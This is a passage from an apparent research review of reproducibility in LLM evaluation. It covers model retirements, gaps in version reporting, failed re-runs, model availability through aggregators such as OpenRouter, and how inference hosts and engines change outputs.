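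Abstracts are also an unreliable source for model versions. Authors who write "GPT-4" in the abstract may name the snapshot in the methods section, and Wolfrath and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed snapshots named only there. They gave every "GPT-4" paper the same retirement date, although OpenAI has not retired all GPT-4 snapshots at the same time. They had to drop papers that gave only a bare name like "ChatGPT", because no single retirement date fits such a name, but those papers are the hardest to reproduce.

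Some of the study's figures and dates are inconsistent. The abstract gives 61,077 PubMed abstracts and the results section gives 65,955, but the reported 13.9% fits only the smaller number. The search ends in March 2026 in one place and July in another. The total is 8,931 both before and after the restriction to 50 models, which is possible only if there were no other models to remove. GPT-5 has 182 papers in the text and 170 in the table. These discrepancies would not change the overall finding, but the code is available only on request, so readers cannot easily find the cause.

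### Whether papers identify the model they used

Model retirement is only one obstacle to repeating a study, though Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, call deprecated models the only factor directly linked to language models. Anyone repeating a study also needs to know the model version, the test date and the prompts. Several teams have read full papers to see how often authors report these details.

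*Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová et al., 2024) reviewed early work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Two later surveys in medicine used MI-CLEAR-LLM, a checklist that Park (2025) describes as a minimal set of essential items for reporting medical studies of large language models. *Adherence of Studies on Large Language Models for Medical Applications* (Ko, Heo et al., 2025) applied it to papers in leading medical journals. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong et al., 2026) combined it with a second checklist to assess radiology papers.

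| Survey | Papers | Version | Date of the test | Full prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloccu and colleagues | 212, up to October 2023 | 29% gave the version or the test period | Included in the 29% | 91% |
| Ko and colleagues | 159, up to June 2024 | 96.9% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| Suh and colleagues | 246, up to December 2024 | 27.6% | 35.8% | 41.1% |

Ko and colleagues found that 96.9% of medical papers give the model version, while Suh and colleagues found that only 27.6% of radiology papers do. The figures probably differ because Suh's team asked for the exact version, while Ko's asked only for a version, which "GPT-4" would presumably satisfy. The two teams share several members, so a general difference in strictness seems unlikely. The lower figure is more relevant to someone planning a re-run, because they can't tell from "GPT-4" which snapshot to request.

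A test date can partly make up for a missing model version, as with DeepSeek's undated model name, and about half of the papers in Ko and colleagues' sample reported the date. But of the 84 studies that explained how they reached the model, 55 used a public chat interface such as ChatGPT rather than an API. API retirement dates are a poor guide to when a model left a chat product, so relying on a developer's API schedule, as Wolfrath and colleagues did, may give the wrong retirement date for these studies.

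Suh and colleagues found no significant improvement in the reporting of versions or dates after July 2024, when the first of their two checklists came out. The share of papers with full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3%. This is weak evidence against checklists, because the sample ends only five months after the first one came out, and many authors had probably finished their papers before they could have read one.

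Surveys of software engineering research show a similar problem with definitions. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) reports that 92.3% of the papers in its sample name the model but only 16.4% specify the exact version. In *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025) found versioning problems in only 32.2% of 640 papers. This should be higher than the share of papers without an exact model version in the first survey, because it also covers datasets and software packages. Siddiq and colleagues may have accepted less precise model names.

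Their yearly figures rise from 12.5% in 2022 to 40.8% in 2025. Part of the rise could come from a change in the sample, which draws newer papers from three top conferences and older papers from a much wider range of outlets. However, those conferences formally check authors' code and data, which might be expected to reduce problems. Of the 34 papers from 2025 that earned a badge in such a check, 17 still had a versioning problem. A reviewer can confirm that a script runs today without noticing that it calls a model by an undated name.

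Siddiq and colleagues also found that 199 papers did not provide their exact prompt templates. Their definition of a "model" problem includes missing templates, but they count only 59 papers in that category. That count is therefore probably too low, and it does not show that problems with model access and settings are rare.

### The missing count for AI safety

Nobody seems to have published a count of retired models in AI safety papers. The nearest survey is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, with two reviewers for each paper. It lists 14 of them under generative AI safety. The survey covered nine faults, including "model ambiguity", which means a reader cannot tell exactly which snapshot or numerical precision a paper used. This fault affected more than 20% of the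 papers reviewed. The survey did not check whether the models were still available, so a paper that named a retired snapshot could still pass.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) covers the code that accompanies safety benchmarks. Only 16% of the benchmark papers had flawless installation guides, and another 13% had guides that worked but left out version details. The share with working guides that left out version details was 33% for benchmarks on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. These are mostly problems with the test software, and they can prevent another group from reproducing a result even when the model is still running.

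The biomedical percentages may not apply to safety research. Safety researchers often post preprints, which shortens the time between testing and publication, and some of their methods require open weights. Both would reduce the share of papers that appear after a model's retirement. But safety researchers also tend to test the newest models, many of which have had much shorter lifespans than GPT-4. A useful count would require reading the full papers and recording the snapshot and test date for each model, and the reporting surveys suggest that many papers include neither.

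## What happened when researchers tried to run studies again

Angermeir and colleagues tried to re-run studies from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences about a year after publication, and reported the results in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*. They started with 85 articles that described experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data. The researchers could run five of the 18. None of the five fully reproduced the original results, and two reproduced them in part.

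### Missing code and retired models

The team ruled out most of the 85 articles before it needed to check whether the model still existed. Thirty-five came with no code or data, and another 15 had gaps that the team could not fill. Eight did not name the model they had used. The team also ran into problems with almost all of the 18 that looked complete.

| Obstacle | Articles affected, out of 18 |
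|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other files | 6 |
| Missing or conflicting versions of software libraries | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Retired models | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |
| Code that would not run at all | 2 |
| No handling of errors or overlong prompts during a run | 2 |
| A retired outside service other than the model | 1 |

An article can appear in several rows, so the totals show little about what stopped each study. No study in the sample failed solely because a developer had retired its model. Of the 13 studies that never ran, ten had no retired model, and the other three had a retired model and at least one other fault, such as broken code. The remaining two studies with retired models were among the five that ran, but only parts of them could be repeated.

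This may understate the effect of retirement. The team could sometimes fix code or install an older library, but it could not restore a retired model. In the three studies with both kinds of problem, retirement may have been what prevented reproduction, but Angermeir and colleagues do not say. They also chose not to contact the original authors, to keep their attempts independent, so some of the ten studies without a retired model might have been reproducible with a missing file that the original authors could have sent.

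Conference reviewers had certified some of this code as reusable. The team judged that about half of the certified articles did not meet that standard a year later. Most of the code the team checked had not changed since the conferences, but the team could not tell whether the reviewers had been lenient or something else had broken in the meantime.

### The five studies that ran

The five studies covered code translation (Pan and colleagues), code summaries (Ahmed and colleagues), text-search patterns known as regular expressions (Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues), security flaws in code (Zhou and colleagues) and the parsing of software logs (Xiao and colleagues). The team ran four of them 30 times each but ran the translation study 15 times, because each run of it cost about $30 and the limit was $500 per study. All the runs cost a little under $600 in total, so money was a minor obstacle compared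 with the state of the code.

For each result, the team estimated the range that would contain 95% of repeated runs. It used a Bayesian bootstrap, which gives the observed results random weights, recalculates the percentiles and repeats this 10,000 times. The team counted a result as likely to be reproducible if the original figure lay inside the range.

| Task | Snapshot in the original study | Snapshot in the new runs | Original figures inside the range |
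|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | GPT-4, not specified | June 2023 | 0 of 2 |
| Code summaries | GPT-3.5 Turbo, not specified; most experiments used a model since retired | "0125" | None |
| Regular expressions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023; other models included one since retired | "0125" | 5 of 26 |
| Security flaws | GPT-3.5, not specified | "0125" | About two-thirds |
| Log parsing | Specified | No substitution reported | 25 of 32 |

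If nothing had changed, about one figure in twenty would fall outside its range by chance. For the regular-expression study, that would be one or two figures, but the team found 21 outside their ranges. The gaps in the translation study were much larger. Pan and colleagues had reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but the new range was 45.6% to 55.3%. For translations from Go, the original figure was 85.5% and the new range was 50.1% to 54.5%.

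This result doesn't establish that GPT-4 got worse, because it has other possible explanations. Pan and colleagues had named only "GPT-4", so the team had to choose a snapshot and may have tested a different one. The team also had to write its own software to run the translated programs in five languages, and an error in it could have made correct translations look wrong. OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot in October 2026, so other researchers can no longer use OpenAI's standard API to find out which explanation is right.

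The code-summary study is more worrying, because its conclusion changed as well as its scores. Ahmed and colleagues had found that adding information about the code to a prompt improved the summaries. In the new runs, this still helped slightly for Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP. The team suspects that a newer snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo needs different prompts. One of the team's tables lists the original snapshot as specified, but according to their description of the study, neither the article nor the code named one. The experiments that tested each kind of added information separately had used code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had retired, so nobody could repeat them.

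The method also makes it easier for an unstable result to pass. In the study of security flaws, one measure of precision varied between 50% and 82% across the 30 runs. The original 75.2% fell inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any plausible figure would have. Angermeir and colleagues warn readers to treat this partial success with caution. The log parser's results varied much less, and the original figures that fell outside the range were close to it. For example, one original score was 0.881, and the lowest new result was 0.897.

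Four of the five attempts therefore used a snapshot that may have differed from the original, so they were at least partly replications rather than re-runs. The exception, the log-parsing study, came closest to its original results. This would be expected if pinning a snapshot works, but it is a single case, and many of the study's scores were so close to the maximum that they had little room to change. OpenAI says it does not change a pinned model in ways that affect its outputs, but the team could not test this because so few of the studies had pinned a snapshot.

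### The loss of text-davinci-003

The regular-expression study included text-davinci-003, which OpenAI withdrew on 4 January 2024 along with its other older completion models. OpenAI recommended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct as a replacement. The team found that text-davinci-003 was no longer available and left it out.

The same retirement affected Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich, who had used text-davinci-003 in a published study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) recounts their 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, which calls for better ways of retiring AI systems. Johnson and Obradovich could no longer submit their own prompts to the model, although other people could still inspect their data and code. Missing materials cannot explain this failure, because they were trying to repeat their own study. The case isolates the effect of retirement better than any of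 the 18 software engineering studies, but it is a single, self-reported case.

### A host that withdrew half of a ranking

Sarkar had a similar experience within weeks. Sarkar was testing whether language models give consistent answers when asked to list the rules and conditions in a prompt. Sarkar submitted each prompt two to five times and scored the agreement between lists by dividing the number of items in both by the number in either. For example, two lists of ten items that share eight would score 8/12, or 0.67. Eight models had enough results to be ranked, and their average scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.96.

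Sarkar took all the measurements through one commercial host between 30 May and 11 June 2026, and called every model again on 17 August. The host had withdrawn four of the eight ranked models on 15 July, 34 days after the last measurement. Each call to those four returned the code 410, which means "gone", and a retirement date, so the cause could not be a temporary fault.

The host dropped ten of the 15 models that Sarkar named, three on 16 June and seven on 15 July. Six of the ten were never in the ranking, either because they returned too few results or because Sarkar had only tried them as substitutes. The loss of four of the eight ranked models is therefore a better measure of what the study lost.

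Those four included the top two, MiniMax-M2.1 and Gemma 3 12B. MiniMax-M2.1 ranked first based on only three prompts, while Gemma had completed 22. When Sarkar resampled the prompts thousands of times, each model kept its place in only 68% of the samples, so their order was still uncertain. Running more prompts on MiniMax-M2.1 could have helped settle it, but the host no longer allowed this.

Sarkar's conclusion that nobody can re-examine these models goes too far. The models were open, so the only certain loss was the hosted service, and a well-equipped desktop computer can run a model the size of Gemma 3 12B. But Sarkar could not verify which weights the host had been running, so testing a local copy could show whether Gemma is consistent in general, but not whether Sarkar's score for that host was right.

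### What 293 saved outputs could still answer

Sarkar had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs, and could use them to correct and extend the study without calling any model.

The first use was to find out how the lists differed. The number or types of items had changed in nearly half of the disagreements, while the model had kept the same structure and renamed the items in only about a fifth. Software that standardizes names would therefore remove only that fifth.

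Sarkar also checked whether consistent answers were correct. Most of the prompts contained explicitly marked rules, so each output could be compared with a known answer. On average, the models found 86% of the marked items, but about one in five of the items they presented as copied matched no mark in the prompt. Mistral Large 3 was slightly more consistent than the much smaller Ministral 3 8B, but less accurate.

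The saved outputs also revealed a mistake in Sarkar's own analysis. To estimate how many repetitions a test needs, Sarkar had checked how soon the average number of items settled. The documentation described the tolerance as a share of the average, but the code used a fixed 0.05 items. With the fixed tolerance, 50 of the 98 combinations of model and prompt settled before the last run, compared with 80 when the tolerance was 5% of the average. A table of averages would not have revealed the mistake, and Sarkar estimates that half of the paper would have been impossible to check if only the summary tables had survived.

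This archive is incomplete because Sarkar began saving outputs partway through the study. It covers 20 of the 22 prompts and has nothing for the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. Sarkar also couldn't tell from the outputs whether the ranking would hold for ordinary prompts without marked rules, and ran a second experiment to find out. It used 11 models that the host still served, but only four had been in the original ranking. Those four ranked similarly in both experiments, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but a correlation that strong can easily arise by chance with so few models (p = 0.20).

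### A timeout that looked like an unavailable model

An earlier version of Sarkar's study called the models of two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu, "structurally" inaccessible. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed in all 27 logged attempts. Zhipu's GLM-4.7 succeeded five times, but on only two prompts, and the study required three.

Sarkar later found a more likely explanation in the test software, which timed out after 60 seconds and recorded any slower reply as a failed connection. Users could not change this limit. Both developers make reasoning models, whose hidden reasoning can take longer than 60 seconds, so the software could easily have recorded a working model as unreachable.

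Sarkar tested 11 models that the host was still serving. With a limit of 1,500 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), eight of them reached the limit and returned unusable answers. With 8,000 tokens, all 11 gave valid answers, though one took 77.7 seconds and the original software would have recorded it as unreachable. The original study had set no token limit, so this problem is separate from the timeout.

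This is good evidence that the software could falsely report a model as unavailable, but weaker evidence that it did so here. A newer DeepSeek model answered in about 34 seconds and a newer GLM model in about 12, both well within the time limit, although the prompt was simpler than the original. Sarkar withdrew the claim and named the timeout as the most likely cause, but left the question unresolved. A few calls to DeepSeek-V3.1 with a longer timeout would probably have settled it, but the host had withdrawn the model in July, before Sarkar looked.

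### Moving four models from Groq to OpenRouter

Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, describes losing access to several open-weight models and finding them again through an aggregator. Pall had tested 12 models, six of them through Groq, on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. By 3 September 2026, Groq's catalogue listed only two of the six and no longer included Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B or Kimi K2. Groq had announced the withdrawal of Qwen3-32B and Llama 4 Scout on 17 July, and it cut off Llama 3.3 70B for most customers on 16 August.

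Pall found all four models on OpenRouter and ran the questions again to see whether scores had depended on the maximum reply length, which had varied between models. The new runs set that maximum at 512 tokens for every model and kept each reply in full. The original software had cut stored replies at 200 to 500 characters, and more than one in eight of the replies that a judge model later assessed for Pall had reached that limit. The results below, for the four models and three useful comparisons, are converted from percentages to numbers of correct answers.

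| Model | Route, original → new | Maximum reply in tokens | Correct answers out of 406 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Groq → OpenRouter | 200 → 512 | 340 → 344 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Groq → OpenRouter | 1,024 → 512 | 338 → 328 |
| Qwen3-32B | Groq → OpenRouter | 1,024 → 512 | 347 → 341 |
| Kimi K2 | Groq → OpenRouter | 512 → 512 | 331 → 330 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Groq → Groq | 512 → 512 | 312 → 304 |
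| Llama 3 8B | Pall's computer, both times | 300 → 512 | 317 → 334 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | OpenRouter, both times | 2,048 → 512 | 305 → 348 |

The four models that moved to new hosts each gained or lost at most ten correct answers. GPT-OSS 20B lost eight with the same host and reply limit, and Llama 3 8B gained 17 on the same computer. The moves therefore had no obvious effect on the scores, although several things changed at once and their effects could have canceled out. Pall treats the differences as the combined effect of all the changes.

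DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 43 correct answers and rose from last to second among the 11 models included in both runs, even though its name on OpenRouter had not changed. Pall considers the old limit on stored replies and a change in how a host served the model as possible causes, but does not settle on either.

A matching model name at another host also didn't guarantee the same model or the same test. For Kimi K2, Pall used the snapshot labeled "0711", but could no longer tell which build Groq had served in the original study. The two scores differ by only one answer, which is reassuring, but two builds of the same model could easily score that close together. Qwen3-32B reasoned at length by default on its new host, so Pall added an instruction to every prompt to turn this off, which meant the test was no longer strictly a re-run.

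Pall could not repeat the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The original run had gone through Google's cloud platform, but a call with a new API key returned an error saying that the model was closed to new users. The loss was important because the study's main finding was that the ranking depends on the scoring method, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had moved further than any other model, from tenth place under exact text matching to first when another language model judged the answers. Others can still rescore the model's original answers, which Pall had published.

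### How far these attempts generalize

A failed call to a retired model is strong evidence only that a particular account could not reach that model at that host on that day. A changed score is much harder to interpret, because in most of these attempts the researchers had to repair code, guess the snapshot, change the settings or switch hosts, and any of these could have affected the score. Isolating a change in the model would require complete code, a pinned snapshot and host, saved outputs from the original run, and a second run done before the retirement date. Only the log-parsing study may have come close to meeting these conditions.

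Only Angermeir and colleagues began with a defined set of published studies, so only their work can support an estimate of how common the problem is. Retired models affected five of the 18 studies that looked complete, or 28%. The article's text gives the number as "at least four", but its list contains five. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between one in eight and one in two. The sample was not random, because the team considered only OpenAI's models and two conferences, and at the second conference only articles whose code had earned a badge.

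The other cases became known because researchers noticed their own models had disappeared and wrote about it. Nobody knows how many others lost models without reporting it, or went back after a year and found everything still working. Sarkar's results come from a single host that withdrew models in two large batches, and a study on a different host might have lost none that summer.

None of these researchers tried to reproduce a safety result. Software could check the results of most of their tasks, for example by testing whether a translated program runs. A refusal rate also depends on content filters and hidden instructions, which a host can change without changing the weights, so re-runs of safety tests might be less stable than the re-runs in these studies.

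## Models that studies could not test through an aggregator

A model can also be missing from a study from the start because researchers tried to test it but could not get usable replies. Three large studies from 2026 list such failures in enough detail to compare. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tested 205 models on how many identical symbols they could count before losing track, and excluded four. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as who qualifies for a subsidized medicine, and excluded two.

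*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026), the study closest to AI safety, tested models' honesty by checking whether they admit ignorance when asked about invented people, recent events or details missing from a document. The team registered 21 routes, or particular ways of reaching a model, such as one host's API. Fifteen completed the test, and six failed checks that the team had set in advance.

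### Exclusions sorted by cause

| Model | Study | What the researchers saw | Likely source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Dai and Fan | A catalogue entry, but a 404 error on calls | No host behind the listing |
| Gemma 4 31B | Epstein | A 405 error on all 284 calls | The host or its link to the aggregator |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Dai and Fan | An error whenever the instructions demanded a bare number | The only host serving them |
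| MiniMax-M1 | Dai and Fan | Two test runs that ended in host errors | The host |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Epstein | 67 empty replies out of 284 | Unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Şenol and colleagues | A third of the answers cut off mid-sentence | The host |
| Six unnamed routes | Şenol and colleagues | Failed preset checks | Varied |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Dai and Fan | The reply "safe" to every prompt | A model unsuited to the task |

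Mistral 7B Instruct is the only clear case of a listed model without an endpoint. Dai and Fan ran six other open-weight models with up to 120 billion parameters on local machines, so they could probably have run this much smaller one too. That would have given them a score for a local copy, though not for a hosted service.

Mistral Small and Qwen Coder were harder to diagnose because both models worked. They answered counting questions normally when Dai and Fan removed the instruction to reply with only a number, but with that instruction, the host returned an error every time. No other host served either model. The test software received the host's 500 error as a 200 response with the error message in the body. It treated any reply without a number as a failure to count and stopped after ten consecutive failures. If nobody had read the response bodies, the results could have listed two working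 models as unable to count.

The causes are less clear for the two models Epstein excluded, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. He sent each question twice, once alone and once with the relevant rule, which made 284 calls per model. He used OpenRouter with fallback turned off, so when one host rejected the calls to Gemma with a 405 error, no other host could take over. A 405 normally means that a server does not accept that type of request, which suggests a faulty connection more than a withdrawn model. Qwen answered some questions and returned empty replies to the rest. Epstein excluded it because the questions it had answered might not be typical of the whole set, but he did not establish why the other replies were empty.

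According to OpenRouter, empty replies can occur while a model is starting up or a host is adding capacity, and retrying may help. Retrying does not help when hidden reasoning has used up the length limit. The reply's record then lists "length" as the reason for stopping, and the reasoning token count is close to the total. Epstein sent no reasoning setting, so Qwen could have failed this way, but the published figures are not enough to confirm it.

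How many models a study excludes also depends on its own rules. Şenol and colleagues rejected any reply for which the host reported hidden reasoning and excluded routes that systematically returned such replies, so a reasoning model could fail their checks while working perfectly. They also required evidence of each model's training cutoff date, because some of their questions were about later events. Their six failures out of 21 are therefore a poor estimate of how often models are unavailable.

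Dai and Fan were more permissive. They wanted to set every model's temperature to zero, but 33 of their 205 models had no temperature control. They kept these models and marked them in the data, because excluding them would have removed OpenAI's entire reasoning line. A reader might then have concluded that the models were unavailable, when they only lacked a temperature setting.

### Developers that an aggregator does not carry

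A developer's absence from the aggregator leaves less evidence than a failed call. Researchers often choose candidate models from the aggregator's catalogue, so they may never consider a model that isn't listed, and so have no exclusion to report. Neither Dai and Fan nor Epstein attributes an exclusion to a missing developer. Şenol and colleagues give the reasons for their six failed routes in a supplement.

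One version of OpenRouter's page on endpoints lists nearly 80 hosts, including the South Korean developer Upstage but not Naver, another South Korean company with its own language models, or Russia's Yandex. A study that relied on OpenRouter at that time could have tested Naver's or Yandex's private models only if one of the listed hosts had served them. A safety comparison that claimed to cover models from South Korea or Russia would need to mention this limit.

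The list also goes out of date. Epstein's records show that Makora and Sail Research served his requests to Kimi K3 in September 2026, but neither appears in that version of the documentation. A missing name is therefore weak evidence about what the aggregator carries today, and researchers have to check the live catalogue.

The catalogue can also differ between accounts. OpenRouter's *List models filtered by user provider preferences, privacy settings, and guardrails* describes a second listing, which shows only the models that a user's settings allow. Requests through OpenRouter's European address get a list of only the models that the company can route within the EU. Two groups could therefore query the same aggregator on the same day and find different models. Refusing to let hosts collect data can also reduce the choice of hosts. Epstein refused this to keep his unpublished questions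 out of future training sets.

### An availability check, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to include Gemma 4 31B in the 100-prompt refusal test, but the first call fails. They can narrow down the cause in a few steps.

The researcher first looks up the exact model name in OpenRouter's full catalogue listing and in the listing filtered by account settings. If the name appears only in the full listing, the account's restrictions are probably why the model is unavailable. If the entry has an expiration date, OpenRouter may remove the model after that date, but a host can also stop serving a model that has no expiration date.

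The researcher then requests the model's endpoint list. If the request returns a 404, OpenRouter does not recognize the name. If it returns an empty list, the model has an entry but no host. The catalogue entry links to this list, but software that follows the link should check that the model name matches. In OpenRouter's own sample entry for GPT-4, the link leads to the endpoints of GPT-5.4.

If there are endpoints, the list gives their recent uptime, but high uptime does not guarantee that a study can use an endpoint. OpenRouter calculates it as

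uptime = successful requests ÷ (successful requests + errors) × 100,

and leaves out requests that the host turned away because of a rate limit. If a host receives 1,000 requests, turns away 900, answers 99 and fails on one, its uptime is 99%. A researcher sending thousands of prompts could find that endpoint almost unusable.

The next step is to send a test prompt with the study's real instructions, settings and reply format. A simple greeting would have produced a normal reply from both models that failed under Dai and Fan's instructions. For this reason, Şenol and colleagues used a test request in the same form as their study prompts. They also waited up to 120 seconds for each reply and made up to five attempts, with longer pauses each time. Sarkar's shorter limit of 60 seconds may have made a working model look unreachable.

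The researcher should then read the whole reply, even after a 200 status code, because the reply can still report an error. In a sample error from OpenRouter, the text is empty and the reason for stopping is "error". For most errors, OpenRouter passes on the host's error code when one is available. For a 500 error, it replaces the message with generic text and withholds the host's code, so the researcher may learn that a server failed but not why. The reply still includes a separate field, `error_type`, which OpenRouter recommends using to tell errors apart.

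A normal reply shows that some model answered, but not which one. Dai and Fan examined a reseller that offered Claude, GPT and Grok models under 16 names. They sent counting tasks of 210 different lengths to 13 of these names and compared the mistakes with their earlier results. All eight Claude names they tested were answered by the same model, and all five GPT and Grok names by one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed this. A test prompt would have suggested that all these models were available, although requests to the Grok names often timed out.

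If the test prompt fails, the researcher can repeat it over several days to distinguish a short outage from a lasting one. The researcher can also change one condition at a time. Removing the system instruction, as Dai and Fan did, shows whether the host rejects the format. Allowing other hosts shows whether the problem is limited to one endpoint. In *Token Arena*, Gao, Wang and Yu (2026) send requests to 78 endpoints every five minutes from three regions, but far fewer requests are enough to decide whether to include a model in a study.

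The last options are the developer's own API or, for an open-weight model, another host or a download. OpenAI's model list has an optional field for the shutdown date. A model that OpenAI labels "legacy" gets no more updates but may still work. A permission error suggests a restricted release.

The researcher can then record the result with its date, route, settings and error. Epstein's account of Gemma 4 31B would then read, "On 6–7 September 2026, all 284 calls through OpenRouter returned a 405, with fallback off and data collection denied." The record would be more useful if it also included the host's name, the text of the error and the result of a later attempt. Another group could then repeat the request and see whether the fault had gone.

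### Why "unavailable" needs a route and a date

Between 2 and 5 August 2026, a month before Epstein's calls to Gemma 4 31B failed, Şenol and colleagues got usable replies from the model to all 3,000 of their questions. They may have used a different host from Epstein, or the fault may have appeared after they finished. Either way, it would be wrong for a paper to call the model "unavailable in 2026" without qualification.

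The same study also included Claude 3 Haiku, more than three months after Anthropic had retired it. Amazon Bedrock still listed the model at the time, so the team presumably reached it there or through another host. A researcher who tried only Anthropic's API would have received a 404 and might have concluded that nobody could still test the model.

Availability can also depend on the instructions. Mistral Small 3.1 was available through Dai and Fan's route except when the instructions asked for only a number. Many automated evaluations also restrict the reply format, for example by asking a model to choose A, B, C or D. Two research teams could therefore call the same endpoint on the same day and disagree about whether the model worked.

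### What happens when a study hides the failure

Researchers cannot learn from a failed call how the model would have answered, so a score of zero is false. If Epstein had marked the rejected calls as wrong answers, Gemma 4 31B would have scored 0% and come last, below Llama 4 Maverick at 51.5%. He recorded calls that returned nothing as errors and excluded them from every score.

In a refusal test, blank replies can push the measured refusal rate up or down, depending on how the judge labels them. Suppose 24 of 100 prompts get a blank reply, about the same share as for Qwen 3.8 27B, and the model refuses 60 of the other 76. The refusal rate is 79% if the blanks are left out, 84% if the judge counts them as refusals, and 60% if it counts them as compliance. The true rate for all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 60% to 84%. Leaving out the blanks gives a reasonable estimate only if they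 are unrelated to the content of the prompts. They may well be related, because a harmful request can trigger a filter or a long stretch of hidden reasoning.

Şenol and colleagues calculated similar limits for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They recalculated its score twice, first excluding the answers that seemed to be cut off, then counting the wrong ones among them as cautious. The model ranked anywhere from sixth to fifteenth, depending on the treatment. They published its scores but left it out of the ranking and the statistical tests. This keeps more information than dropping the model without comment and prevents readers from relying on an uncertain rank.

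Dropping failed models can also bias which models a study covers. Dai and Fan or Epstein lost six models because calls failed or came back empty. Five have between 7 and 32 billion parameters, while the sixth, MiniMax-M1, is much larger. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but smaller models may be more likely to be lost if only one host serves them. A safety study that lost such models without reporting the loss could mainly describe the largest and most popular models.

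A missing model can change the scores of the models that remain. Epstein's first release left out any question that no model had answered correctly, assuming the question was unclear. When he added 15 models in September, some of them correctly answered questions that all ten earlier models had missed. The test then included those questions and counted them as errors for the earlier models. The earlier models' scores changed by up to about 1.4 points, partly because Epstein had also fixed two questions at the same time.

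Replacing a failed model with a newer one can have a larger effect. In Epstein's results, Kimi K2.6 answered 61.8% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 14.7%, while its successor, Kimi K3, scored 78.1% and declined 1.5%. A study that used K3 in place of K2.6 without disclosing it would have greatly overstated K2.6's accuracy and understated how often it declines to answer. Newer models do not always score higher. Qwen 3.8 Max scored 57.4%, against 64.7% for Qwen 3.7 Max, though a gap of that size could be due to chance. Epstein never replaces a model with its successor and gives each its own row.

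Reaching the intended model by another route can change the test. Epstein tested three new Claude models in October through a subscription to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gives no reason for the change of route. He could not enforce the reply format, did not send a temperature setting, and could not record whether the tool added instructions. One of the three, Claude Haiku 5.5, declined 20.4% of the questions, more than any other model, and Epstein warns that the route may explain part of this. He also sent Anthropic all 112 of his unpublished questions with no way to refuse data collection. He reports the three models as a separate group and plans to test them again through OpenRouter.

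## Whether one model name gives the same model across hosts and dates

A call can return a normal reply under the right name from a different model than the one in the original study. In October 2026, for example, one host on OpenRouter appears to have answered requests for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with Google's Gemma 4. Such substitution seems to be rare. More often, a host runs the weights it advertises but prepares the prompt, does the arithmetic or cuts off the reply differently from other hosts. Researchers who compared hosts have reported differences of about two to nineteen percentage points.

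### How replies can change when the weights do not

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. The host first puts the prompt into a chat template, which adds markers that separate the instructions, the user's message and the reply. The host's inference software, or engine, then uses the weights to score every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It repeats this until the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches the host's length limit. At temperature zero, the engine always picks the token with the highest score, so two hosts with the same weights should in theory give the same reply.

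One model name often doesn't give the same model across hosts, partly because some hosts depart from the developer's template. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an audit, AgentProv, which found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints for open-weight models did not follow the official template. Some of these hosts had added their own instructions. An extra line telling the model to be careful could shift the refusal rate across all 100 prompts of the refusal test, and the researcher would never see that line.

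Rounding can also change a model's output. Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. At 16-bit precision, for instance, 2,048 + 1 gives 2,048 because the format cannot represent 2,049. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 2,048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050. Engines order their sums differently, and a single engine may change the order depending on how many requests the server is handling. Quantization rounds the weights themselves, which adds a larger error.

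*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that replies can change significantly with the number of requests processed together and with the number and version of the graphics processors. The effect was greatest in reasoning models, where a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. Usually one token scores much higher than the others, and rounding makes no difference. But if a token that opens a refusal and one that opens an answer have almost equal scores, rounding can determine whether the model refuses or answers.

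Setting the temperature to zero is therefore not enough. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends combining it with fixed seeds, saved raw outputs and system fingerprints, which are codes that some hosts return to identify their current configuration. The fingerprints change often, so they are more useful for detecting a change than for reversing it.

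### The same weights in six engines

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on identical hardware at temperature zero to measure the effect of the engine alone. They kept the weights at 16-bit precision, applied the chat template themselves and sent one request at a time. They compared five popular engines with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, on four benchmarks. The results below come from two of them, GSM8K (1,319 school math problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 hard science questions).

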